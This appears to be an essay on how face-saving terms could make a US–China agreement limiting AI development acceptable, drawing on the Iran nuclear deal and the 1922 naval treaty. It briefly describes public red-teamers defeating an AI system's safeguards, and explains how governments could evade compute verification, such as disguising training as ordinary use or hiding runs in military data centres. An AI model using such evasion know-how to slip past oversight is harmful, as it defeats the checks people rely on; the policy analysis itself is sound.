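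Waiting for progress in safety tracks the danger better. It also lets each government hold back with dignity, since it can say it is waiting for the science rather than for its rival. But it is hard to write a test that companies can pass only by making their models safe. Finke describes a case in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

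Governments and companies could also manipulate other conditions. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an AI incident on purpose. If the limits would end only when a particular country joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in force by staying out.

Finke recommends postponing the choice. The limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what restrictions they needed. Finke, however, would put the AI restrictions in place from the start.

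If the limits expire after five years unless the governments agree to renew them, no leader has to tell the public how long they will last. But a government that wants to race again then only has to refuse renewal. Suppose a government would gain 3 points of benefit by racing instead of staying, and lose 5 by breaking a promise. It would stay in an agreement with no end date, because leaving would put it 2 points behind. It would let an agreement with an end date lapse, because it could then race without breaking a promise.

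The draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, has no end date. A conference would review it every three years, but loosening the limits would require the consent of both the United States and China. This protects the limits if one government changes its mind, but it also makes the agreement much harder to sell to American voters, because a president would be asking them to accept a restriction that China could keep in place indefinitely.

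As Finke acknowledges, AI would keep improving under a ceiling on computing power alone, so a president could truthfully say that American AI was still advancing. The improvement could be large. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations at the end of Finke's five years would achieve as much as one of 2.4 × 10²⁶ at the start. The draft's restrictions on research would prevent these gains, but the president could then no longer truthfully say that American AI was advancing.

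### Leaving early

Many arms-control treaties let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The country doesn't have to accuse anyone of cheating or admit to cheating itself, and it alone decides whether the events are extraordinary enough. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the notice period let it use the threat of leaving to bargain, then suspend its withdrawal just before it took effect.

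Finke would allow withdrawal from an AI agreement at four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would still have time to respond. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave the clause out, partly because the 1922 naval treaty was relatively successful without one. That treaty did not let members leave before the end of 1936, and Japan left on the first date it could.

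The similar-looking clause in the draft by Scher and colleagues works very differently. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it could still face sabotage or military attack if others had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

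Those terms would reassure the countries that stayed, since leaving would no longer let a country start racing quickly. But no American president or Chinese leader would plausibly dismantle the country's AI industry under a rival's supervision to comply with an agreement's exit terms. A government determined to leave would probably stop complying instead. The clause could also put governments off signing, because even a leader who expects to stay wants to be able to tell critics that the country can leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and note that sanctions didn't stop North Korea.

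### Inspectors in both countries

Being inspected is less humiliating when each side inspects the other. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors lived outside an American one in Utah.

Reciprocity can also weaken inspections. American officials had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere at short notice, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse. When Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept intrusive inspections in 1987, they realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to sensitive American sites, and reduced their demand.

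The AI draft would require written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors for any training run above 10²² operations. Each government could therefore veto many projects by the other country's companies. Although these powers are equal, a president might find them harder to explain than the training limit itself.

Challenge inspections are much gentler. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council has unanimously approved the visit. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, while other countries would have no veto. This helps both superpowers save face but leaves an obvious loophole. Refusing an inspection would look suspicious, and Scher and colleagues also rely on spying, whistleblowers and the threat of attack to expose or deter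 cheating.

### What less intrusive methods miss

Inspectors don't necessarily have to read an AI company's code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, compare ways of finding AI chips and checking that nobody is using them for a large training run. In general, a method that requires a country to show less is easier to evade:

| Method | What the country has to show | What inspectors could miss |
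|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Whether a data centre contains AI chips |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where the chips are | What the chips are doing, or a faked location |
| Counting chips on site | The building and its chips | What the chips are doing, or chips moved between visits |
| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | Network equipment | Training methods that need little communication |
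| Power readings | Electricity use | Training disguised as ordinary use |
| Re-running a sample of the work | Code and models | Work on chips that nobody declared |

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data flow one of the most promising methods. During training, chips must exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chip answering users' written questions sends out very little. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. They would check the cables and install cameras, but wouldn't need to see any code. The slow connections might also interfere with permitted services that produce images or video.

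Power readings are even less intrusive, but a government could disguise training as ordinary use by running it 20% slower. To make that harder, an inspector could look at the code once while recording the chips' power draw, and later check only that the pattern hadn't changed. The country would have to show its code for an afternoon rather than permanently.

Re-running a sample of a company's computing work reveals the most about how it used its chips. Inspectors would re-run the sample in a data centre that both governments trusted, and could report only whether the work matched what the company had declared. Both governments would first have to believe that their most valuable code wouldn't leak from the data centre. Scher and Thiergart think some governments may come to guard such code as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

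Most of the technology for discreet verification isn't ready. Tamper-proof chips that report their own activity would take years to develop, and each government would worry that the other had built in a secret way around them. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace missing technology. A government that wants an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more foreign inspectors in its data centres than one that can wait.

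Inspectors need to know exactly what a country has promised and to see whether it is keeping the promise. A leader who wants to save face would prefer a loosely worded promise and no foreigners in the data centre. An agreement can often satisfy both if it is vague only about the reasons for a limit and inspectors keep their detailed findings private. China, for example, could call a limit its own safety rule while inspectors checked an exact number and told outsiders only whether China had met it.

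That compromise fails when inspectors need to see the secret itself. Scher and colleagues suggest lighter monitoring for military and intelligence data centres, partly to make the agreement easier to accept. A government that wanted to hide a forbidden training run would put it in one of these centres. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites could also look unfair.

The draft also makes it hard for a country to admit a mistake. Everyone must assume that an unauthorised run above the limit was aimed at building superintelligence, which stops violators from using innocent intentions as an excuse. But a government whose company exceeded the limit by accident would have a strong reason to conceal the run, since reporting it would mean accepting the most serious accusation in the agreement.

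### The Iran deal of 2015

The nuclear deal that Iran reached in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China combined most of these devices. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

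Iran had long claimed a right to enrich uranium, but Washington denied that such a right existed. After an interim deal in November 2013, President Rouhani said the other countries had recognised this right, while US Secretary of State John Kerry said the text didn't recognise it. The 2015 agreement mentioned Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy but didn't specify whether that included enrichment. It also presented the limits on enrichment as part of Iran's own long-term plan.

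The limits were exact. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. It could keep at most 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and run at most 5,060 centrifuges at its main enrichment plant. Inspectors could therefore check compliance without anyone settling whether Iran had a right to enrich.

The drafting on heavy water, which some reactors use, was looser. The text said that Iran's needs were "estimated to be" 130 tonnes and that it should export any excess. Iran went slightly over that figure twice in 2016 and argued that an estimate wasn't a strict limit. The dispute did little damage because Iran then shipped some of its heavy water abroad, but similar wording on bomb-grade uranium could have wrecked the deal.

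The timing helped Iran as well. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had insisted that sanctions end immediately rather than after Iran had complied. Iran did comply first, spending months removing thousands of centrifuges and shipping out most of its enriched uranium. But the United States and the European Union lifted their sanctions on the same day in January 2016 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed this work, so the public saw an exchange.

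The Iran nuclear deal's main limits on centrifuges were to last about 10 years, and its limits on enrichment levels and stockpiles were to last 15. Some monitoring would continue for 20 or 25 years. Iranian leaders could therefore tell their public that the restrictions were temporary, while American opponents used the same dates to argue that the deal only delayed an Iranian bomb. President Obama lent support to the opponents' argument in April 2015, when he said that by about the thirteenth year the time Iran needed to make enough material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero.

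### Past weapons work and the samples from Parchin

Iran denied ever trying to build a bomb, but the IAEA had evidence that it had. Iran and the agency addressed this dispute in a separate agreement, known as the roadmap. Iran had to answer the agency's questions by a deadline, and the agency had to publish its assessment. To get sanctions relief, Iran had to go through this process but did not have to confess.

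The most awkward question concerned Parchin, a military base near Tehran where the International Atomic Energy Agency suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a bomb. Iran had kept inspectors away since 2012, while satellite images showed workers tearing down structures and moving soil. Under a confidential arrangement in September 2015, Iranian technicians collected samples while the agency monitored them with cameras. This let Iran tell its public that no foreign inspector had taken samples at the base. The agency's head then visited the base briefly.

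The agency said the procedure met its standards, but the arrangement leaked while Congress was debating the deal. Opponents said that Obama was letting Iran inspect itself. The arrangement had helped Iran's government save face, but the Obama administration lost some when it leaked, and the confidentiality made the leak look worse.

In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009. It didn't believe Iran's explanation of the building at Parchin, and said Iran's alterations there had seriously damaged the agency's ability to investigate. Its board still closed the investigation, although Iran never admitted to any of the weapons work.

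This was a reasonable bargain for a limit on future enrichment, because inspectors could count centrifuges without a confession. But they also needed to know what equipment and material Iran had left over from its earlier work. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive on that work from a Tehran warehouse, and documents in it helped lead inspectors to places where they found traces of undeclared uranium. Two governments negotiating an AI agreement could face the same choice over a secret training run that took place before they signed. They could agree not to discuss who had broken which promise, but inspectors would still have to find the model and any copies.

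Iran also accepted a procedure for disputes over other sites. If it refused access, a commission of eight members, including Iran, could vote to order it to let inspectors in, with five votes needed. The United States and its European partners had five votes, so Iran couldn't block an inspection on its own, whereas either superpower could under the AI draft. The procedure could take 24 days.

That would be much too slow for AI. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, 100 times the ceiling in the draft. By the time inspectors got in, the run would be more than 80% complete, and someone could have copied the unfinished model to another site.

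### From withdrawal to war

The US Congress wanted control over the Iran nuclear deal, so it required the president to report every 90 days on whether Iran was complying. The president also had to keep renewing the suspension of sanctions. Because of these frequent deadlines, Donald Trump, who had called the deal one of the worst ever made, had to publicly approve his predecessor's agreement several times in his first year. He refused to certify it in October 2017 and withdrew in May 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the main limits.

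Iran waited a year before it began to exceed the limits in steps. It said it would reverse these steps if it got the promised economic benefits. Each step was small enough to leave room for talks, but together they dismantled the deal. In February 2021 Iran also reduced inspections. It let some of the agency's cameras keep running but said it would withhold the recordings until Washington lifted sanctions. This avoided an open break, but inspectors couldn't see what was happening, and in 2022 Iran removed many of the cameras. By then it was enriching uranium to 60%.

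On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its obligations, largely because of the undeclared uranium. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Two months afterwards, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the old deal that let any member bring back UN sanctions without facing a veto. The clause was due to expire on 18 October. That expiry date had helped Iran accept the deal, but it now forced a confrontation because the three countries risked losing the clause if they waited. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks and let inspectors in, but no agreement followed, and the sanctions returned in September.

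A second and larger war began on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), the two sides agreed on a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum on 18 June that gave them 60 days to negotiate about Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), citing a draft that American officials read out to journalists, reported that the memorandum required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and that it waived sanctions without permanently ending them. Washington could easily withdraw this relief. The 60 days ran out in August without a final deal.

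Inspectors from the IAEA still don't know where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is. Before June 2025 they were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. They visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026. But they have never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

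In November Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, proposed "incremental steps" towards normal inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Small technical visits would let Iran reopen its sites without announcing that it had given in. Six days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany publicly accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*), which probably made those visits harder for Iran to accept.

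Iran's refusal is about security as well as pride. It argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and The Business Times notes that military action has twice followed the agency's findings. Washington has also offered $20 million for information about the nuclear programme, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. A gentler schedule of visits can't remove the fear that inspectors' reports will help someone choose targets. On 5 December Iran's foreign minister said that the June memorandum could still be a basis for talks if Washington was serious.

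### How much the clauses were to blame

The agreement's silence on whether Iran had a right to enrich uranium did almost no harm. Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the enrichment limits for more than three years, including a year after the United States had left the agreement, and conflicting accounts of the agreement never stopped them from measuring anything.

The expiry dates did more damage. They were the hardest issue in European governments' talks to keep Trump in the deal, and he cited them when he left. But he also objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups, which the deal didn't cover, and he disliked the deal as Obama's achievement. Permanent limits might not have satisfied him, and Iran probably wouldn't have accepted them.

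The lack of a binding treaty mattered at least as much. Obama didn't have the Senate votes to ratify one, so he made a political commitment that his successor could drop in a day. An AI agreement between Trump and Xi would have the same weakness unless Congress approved it.

The decision to leave Iran's past unresolved had a more lasting effect, because it led to the findings over which the IAEA's board condemned Iran just before the 2025 war. But Israel had been preparing to attack for months and had other reasons to do it then. Iran had uranium close to bomb grade, and its allies in the region had become much weaker. Iran had built up that uranium only after the United States abandoned the deal, so better clauses on Parchin would probably not have prevented the war.

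## Whether face-saving lowers the risk of escalation or postpones it

Iran kept to the limits in its nuclear deal for more than three years, but ten years after signing it, Iran was at war. Supporters can say the deal prevented a war for most of that time, while critics can say it only postponed one. An AI development agreement would lead to the same argument, especially if governments had signed it only because negotiators made it easier to defend at home.

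It helps to think in yearly risks. Take a breakdown to mean a crisis in which one country uses force or sabotage against the other's AI projects. Suppose that without an agreement the chance of a breakdown is 10% each year. The chance of getting through ten years without one is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 35%, so the chance of a breakdown within ten years is 65%. Now suppose a face-saving agreement cuts the risk to 2% a year for three years. The total then depends mostly on the seven years that follow:

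| Yearly risk in years 1 to 3 | Yearly risk in years 4 to 10 | Chance of no breakdown | Chance of a breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no agreement) | 10% | 0.90¹⁰ = 35% | 65% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.98³ × 0.90⁷ = 45% | 55% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.98³ × 0.95⁷ = 66% | 34% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.98³ × 0.85⁷ = 30% | 70% |

Suppose two countries face a 10% risk of escalation each year, and a face-saving agreement lowers it to 2% for three years. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows the real risk. Without the agreement, the risk of escalation over ten years is 65%. If the annual risk returns to 10% after the three years, the agreement has only postponed the danger, but the ten-year risk still falls to 55% because the countries spent three years in relative safety. If the governments use those years to remove some causes of conflict and the annual risk settles at 5%, the ten-year risk falls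 to 34%. But if the agreement leaves one side bitter and the annual risk rises to 15%, the ten-year risk is 70%, which is worse than having no agreement. The agreement increases the ten-year risk if the annual risk afterward exceeds about 13%.

Postponement is most valuable when the danger is temporary. If the danger would end after three years anyway, perhaps because engineers find a reliable way to verify limits, the agreement cuts the total risk from 27% to 6%. If the danger continues at 10% a year indefinitely, a breakdown is almost certain eventually, and the agreement only delays it.

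### Agreements reached with outside help

Nobody seems to have directly measured how long agreements last when they depend on face-saving arrangements. The closest evidence is about mediators, who often give leaders political cover, and outside pressure, which gives leaders someone else to blame.

In *Agreement without Peace*, Beardsley (2008) tested how mediation affected international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediators helped rivals find terms that both could accept in the short run, but mediation could leave them with a less durable agreement in the long run than they would have reached on their own.

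Beardsley (2013) explains in *Using the Right Tool for the Job* that a mediator with money or troops creates artificial incentives for peace, which last as long as the mediator keeps paying or threatening. In 1993, outsiders pressed Rwanda's government and rebels to sign the Arusha Accords and promised a peacekeeping force. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and Hutu extremists whom the mediators had left out of the process committed the genocide of 1994.

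When the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari mediated between the government and the rebels in the Indonesian province of Aceh, he had no leverage to threaten or reward either side. The agreement he helped write therefore had to rest on what the two sides already wanted, and Beardsley thinks such agreements are more likely to sustain themselves. But a mediator without leverage can do little when the parties aren't ready to settle.

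In *Sticks and carrots for peace*, Ruhe and Volg (2021) re-examined the evidence on crises between states. They report that crises in which mediators used threats and rewards stayed settled for longer than crises with no mediator, but this advantage weakened and stopped being statistically significant after several years. Gentler mediation made no apparent difference.

The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In the last row of the table, the yearly risk from year four onwards is 15%, compared with 10% without an agreement, so a researcher looking at yearly risk would conclude that the agreement has become harmful. But the total chance of a breakdown stays lower than without an agreement until the eighth year. Beardsley (2021), in *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, accepts that the total makes the choice clearer for policymakers, but says that changes in the yearly risk are needed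 to test the theory and still support almost all of the original findings. For AI, the total matters more, provided that someone has decided how many years to count.

Pressure from outsiders has a worse record than mediation. Werner and Yuen (2005) found in *Making and Keeping Peace* that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail when third parties had pushed for them. Ceasefires lasted longer when the fighting had consistently favored one side, so that both sides knew roughly how another war would go. Werner and Yuen argue that even strong enforcement clauses often can't preserve peace if one side believes it could get better terms by fighting again.

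How long a peace lasts seems to depend on the kind of outside pressure behind it. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, a study of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, Pechenkina (2019) found that diplomatic pressure was associated with ceasefires breaking down and military pressure with longer peace, while economic pressure had no long-run effect. Pechenkina argues that all pressure leaves somebody unhappy with the terms, but only the harshest kind makes the harm of another war outweigh the gains. If that applies to AI, international criticism might be strong enough to get a reluctant government to sign a training limit but too weak to make it keep complying.

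These findings count against side payments more than against face-saving wording. A government that values a limit at 10 and racing at 6 may sign only because better wording reduced its loss of face, but a year later the limit is still worth 4 more to it than racing. Another government might value the limit at only 5 and racing at 6, but lose just 2 in face by signing and receive a side payment worth 4 a year. It signs too, because 5 + 4 − 2 is more than 6. If the payments stop, it is better off leaving, because it values racing more than the limit. Side payments can therefore create the fragile agreements that Beardsley describes, by getting a government that would rather race to sign. Wording can't do that, so it shouldn't create such agreements.

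This argument assumes that a leader loses face once, on the day of signing. Some agreements humiliate a government again every year.

### Do dictated settlements last longer?

In a 2003 study of disputes between pairs of states since 1816, the political scientists Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush found that peace lasted longer after imposed settlements, in which one side dictates the terms, than after negotiated ones. If agreements were fragile because outsiders had pushed for them, imposed settlements should have been the most fragile.

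One explanation for why negotiated settlements may be less stable than imposed ones comes from deterrence theory. After an imposed settlement, the winner already has what it wanted, so peace depends only on deterring the loser. After a negotiated settlement, both sides may be dissatisfied, so each has to deter the other, and peace can fail if either does not.

In a larger study, *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008) also found that imposed settlements were the most stable. They followed 2,973 disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001. Once they had taken the type of settlement into account, the outcome of the dispute had no significant effect on how long peace lasted. This suggests that the tendency of imposed settlements to follow clear victories does not by itself explain why they last.

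The most thorough way to impose a settlement is to replace the other government. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, found that peace lasted longer after wars that ended this way. The effect faded when the winner installed a puppet but not when it installed a democracy.

Neither Washington nor Beijing could replace the other's government without risking nuclear war, so neither could secure a durable AI agreement that way. Either could impose only a much weaker settlement, in which the other accepted a limit under threat but kept its government, army and AI laboratories. The studies provide little evidence about how long such a settlement would last.

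Studies of ceasefires conflict on how much the text of an agreement matters. Lo and colleagues found that the strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, whereas earlier research had credited demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions with prolonging it. Scholars of civil war haven't agreed on what makes peace last either, as Caplan (2017) notes in *Why Peace Endures*.

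### Humiliation and later aggression

The finding about imposed settlements seems to clash with Joslyn Barnhart's argument in *The Consequences of Humiliation* (2020) that states often respond to humiliation with aggression. Barnhart treats Germany's reaction to its defeat in the First World War as an example of a general pattern in which humiliated states try to restore their image in their own eyes and others', sometimes decades later. They conquer territory, interfere in other countries and pursue advanced weapons more often than comparable states do.

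*Roundtable XXIII-48* (Rathbun, Larson and colleagues, 2022), a review of Barnhart's book, describes one of its tests. Barnhart gave some American survey respondents one of four short accounts of events that threatened their country's status. These respondents were more willing to support aggressive foreign policies than those who read nothing. Anger explained more of the difference than humiliation or shame did.

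Barnhart also compared states that had lost a military conflict with states that hadn't. Over the following ten years, the defeated states were 42% more likely to start a conflict, anything from a threat to a full war. So if an undefeated state had a 30% chance of starting one in a decade, a defeated state's chance would be about 43%. Barnhart (2021), in *The Consequences of Defeat*, found that recently defeated states also started more disputes than states that had fought to a draw, so having fought at all can't explain the result.

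Barnhart (2017), in *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression*, examined territorial changes from 1816 to 2000 and found that great powers rarely took revenge on the state that had humiliated them. They often targeted weaker, uninvolved countries instead, because a second failure would hurt them too much. France, for example, lost a war to Prussia and its German allies in 1871 and took control of Tunisia in 1881, partly to show that it was still a great power.

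Much of the apparent contradiction may arise because Senese and Quackenbush asked only whether the same two states fought again. If France loses to Germany and then takes Tunisia, their method counts the settlement as a success because France and Germany stayed at peace. A humiliating AI agreement could succeed in the same sense if China did not attack the United States, even if Beijing became more aggressive towards Taiwan or the Philippines.

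There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 42%. Michael Masterson, one of the reviewers, points out that defeat changes a country's economy, politics and army, and that any of these changes could affect whether it fights again. Barnhart's historical cases all ended in conflict, so they can't show how often humiliated states stay peaceful. Signing a training limit is also much milder than losing a war. The nearest precedent in the book is probably the Soviet retreat from Cuba, which Barnhart links to the Soviet nuclear build-up of the late 1960s. A government that felt humiliated by a limit on AI might similarly decide to secretly build the most powerful AI it could.

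Governments also have some influence over what counts as a humiliation. Masterson cites Zheng Wang's research on China's "century of national humiliation", which people usually date from the First Opium War in 1839. The slogan telling Chinese people never to forget this humiliation became popular only in 1915. A later Chinese leader could therefore present an AI agreement as shameful even if Xi had announced it as a success. Careful wording at the signing can't prevent this, but visibly equal terms would make it harder.

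Sparing a rival humiliation can be dangerous because the rival may mistake restraint for weakness. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, studied the opening moves in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019. They found that a state that starts a crisis without violence runs less risk of escalation if it is visibly strong and determined. They also found that rivals were more likely to answer restraint with restraint when the stakes were low. Washington could therefore safely show restraint if a Chinese AI agent broke into a website. It would be less sure of restraint in return in a crisis over a model that Chinese leaders thought might decide whether their government survived.

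### Why difficult disputes make face-saving look bad

Governments don't call in mediators at random, which is a problem for every comparison in these studies. They tend to settle easy disputes themselves. In crises since the First World War, mediation was more likely when leaders expected trouble at home for seeking peace, so mediators tended to be involved in the disputes where saving face was hardest.

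Suppose there are 100 disputes, half of them easy and half hard. Without help, 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones break out again. Face-saving help reduces each of these risks by a quarter, but leaders seek it mostly for the hard disputes:

| | Easy disputes | Hard disputes | All disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With face-saving help | 10 disputes, 15% relapse | 40 disputes, 45% relapse | 39% relapse |
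| Without it | 40 disputes, 20% relapse | 10 disputes, 60% relapse | 28% relapse |

A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that face-saving help made relapse more likely, although it reduced the risk in every dispute.

Researchers try to correct for this problem. Pechenkina matched each ceasefire made under pressure with the most similar one made without pressure, and the results held. But researchers can match conflicts only on things they can record, such as the length of a war or the size of the armies, and not on how much two leaders distrusted each other in private.

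The bias can also make face-saving look more effective than it is. Governments that badly want an agreement will work hard on its wording, and the agreement may last because they wanted it. Bush and Gorbachev's withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 went smoothly largely for that reason. It is therefore hard to tell from the statistics alone whether face-saving makes agreements more or less durable. Following one agreement from start to finish gives a better idea of how resentment builds.

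### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, including 15 still under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

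The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each, and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions the five countries agreed not to start building any for ten years.

Japan's delegation was divided. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan couldn't win a building race against a country with a far larger economy. The navy already took about a third of the government's budget. His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, who was no relation, insisted on 70% of the American tonnage. Japanese planners assumed an attacking fleet had to be one and a half times as strong as the defending one to win. At 70%, the American fleet would be only 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, but at 60% it would be 1.67 times as strong.

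To get Japan to accept 60%, the United States promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain made the same promise about Hong Kong. Japan promised not to fortify Taiwan and several other islands. Without a well-defended base closer than Hawaii, the American fleet would have had to cross more than 6,000 kilometres of ocean to fight near Japan, so 60% might be enough in Japan's own waters.

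Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. The Japanese public was attached to it, partly because schoolchildren had donated money to build it. In return, the United States kept two more ships and Britain could build two.

Japan did quite well militarily. But its compensation was in a clause about distant islands, which few people would think about, while the ratio was a simple number that put Japan below two Western powers. Negotiators trying to save Japan's face would have made the advantage prominent and put the inequality in the technical annexes.

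Katō Tomosaburō accepted the terms and became prime minister a few months later, but he died in 1923. Katō Kanji, who had reportedly declared that war with America began the day Japan gave in, lived until 1939 and became a leader of the officers who opposed the treaty.

A book published in 1931 made the bargain look worse. In it, Herbert Yardley, who had run the American codebreaking office, revealed that codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams during the conference, and that Hughes had known Tokyo would settle for 60% if he held firm. The book sold more than 30,000 copies in Japan.

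By then the resentment had become violent. In 1930 the government of Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi agreed to another naval treaty in London, which extended limits to smaller warships. Its terms came close to the 70% that the navy wanted for those ships, but Hamaguchi had overruled the naval staff to accept them. A nationalist shot him at Tokyo Station that November, and he died of the wound the following year. In May 1932 young naval officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi.

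Japan demanded equal naval limits in 1934, failed to get them and gave notice that it would leave. It walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year. In November 1937, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, less than five years after the limits expired.

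### What fourteen years of limits achieved

The treaty stopped the battleship race, as intended. Governments scrapped dozens of ships and saved a lot of money, and the three powers did not fight one another while the limits lasted.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also settled one rivalry for good. Britain, which had dominated the seas for more than a century, formally accepted naval equality with the United States. The two governments quarrelled over cruisers later in the decade, but neither seriously prepared to fight the other after the 1930s began. The treaty therefore seems to have permanently lowered the risk of war between these two countries, while only postponing it between two others. Equality is probably part of the reason, although Britain and the United States also had far less to fight about.

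Navies looked for ways around the limits in the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but did not cap the number of cruisers, so the powers raced to build ships just under the limit, and Japan secretly built some over it. The treaty also let countries turn some unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into aircraft carriers. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both later launched aircraft against Pearl Harbor.

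The naval ratio did not cause the war, but it helped discredit the Japanese politicians and admirals who favoured cooperation, the people most likely to have kept Japan out of war. Japan's army seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded the rest of China in 1937 for reasons that had little to do with battleships. A 1924 American law that barred Japanese immigrants had caused at least as much anger as the ratio. Japan's immediate reason for attacking in 1941 was that the United States had cut off its oil.

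Without the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by more than five to three, and Japanese nationalists would have had that to resent instead of the treaty's ratio. The limits gave the governments more than a decade to settle their differences over China, but they didn't, and by the time the limits ended this main cause of conflict had grown worse.

### What delay is worth in AI

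Governments can postpone a confrontation over AI while their companies keep developing more powerful systems, or they can postpone the systems themselves. Talks that ease tensions without limiting development only postpone the confrontation, which may then come when there is more to fight over.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect the yearly risk to rise as AI improves. AI systems are harder to count than missiles, so rivals may both think they are ahead. A government might fear that an opponent's AI could find its submarines or build a missile defence that made its nuclear weapons useless. Even a mistaken fear could make that government quicker to strike in a crisis. If the yearly risk of a breakdown rose by two percentage points each year, from 10% to 28%, the chance of one within ten years would be 88%, compared with 65% if the risk stayed at 10%.

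A delay in AI development itself would help with the other great danger, that people lose control of advanced AI. Suppose companies need three years to build a model, and safety researchers need six years to learn how to control it. Without limits, the model arrives three years too early. If companies stop building for three years while the safety work continues, the model and the means to control it are both ready in year six. If the safety work also stops for those three years, because nobody pays for it or because it depends on experiments that the agreement bans, the model still arrives in year six but the researchers don't finish until year nine. If a laboratory carries on in secret, the model arrives in year three, and nobody outside can ask whether it is safe.

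How much difference a three-year delay would make depends on how fast AI is advancing. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the estimates implied an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected timelines have shortened quickly since then, and many researchers now think such systems will arrive within a decade. On the shorter forecasts, the delay might double the time left to prepare.

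Rendall and colleagues also quote a prediction by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, without an agreement to slow down, AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. At that pace, three years would bring about 30 years of normal progress, so governments that took three years to negotiate a definition of an AI incident would be writing rules for outdated technology.

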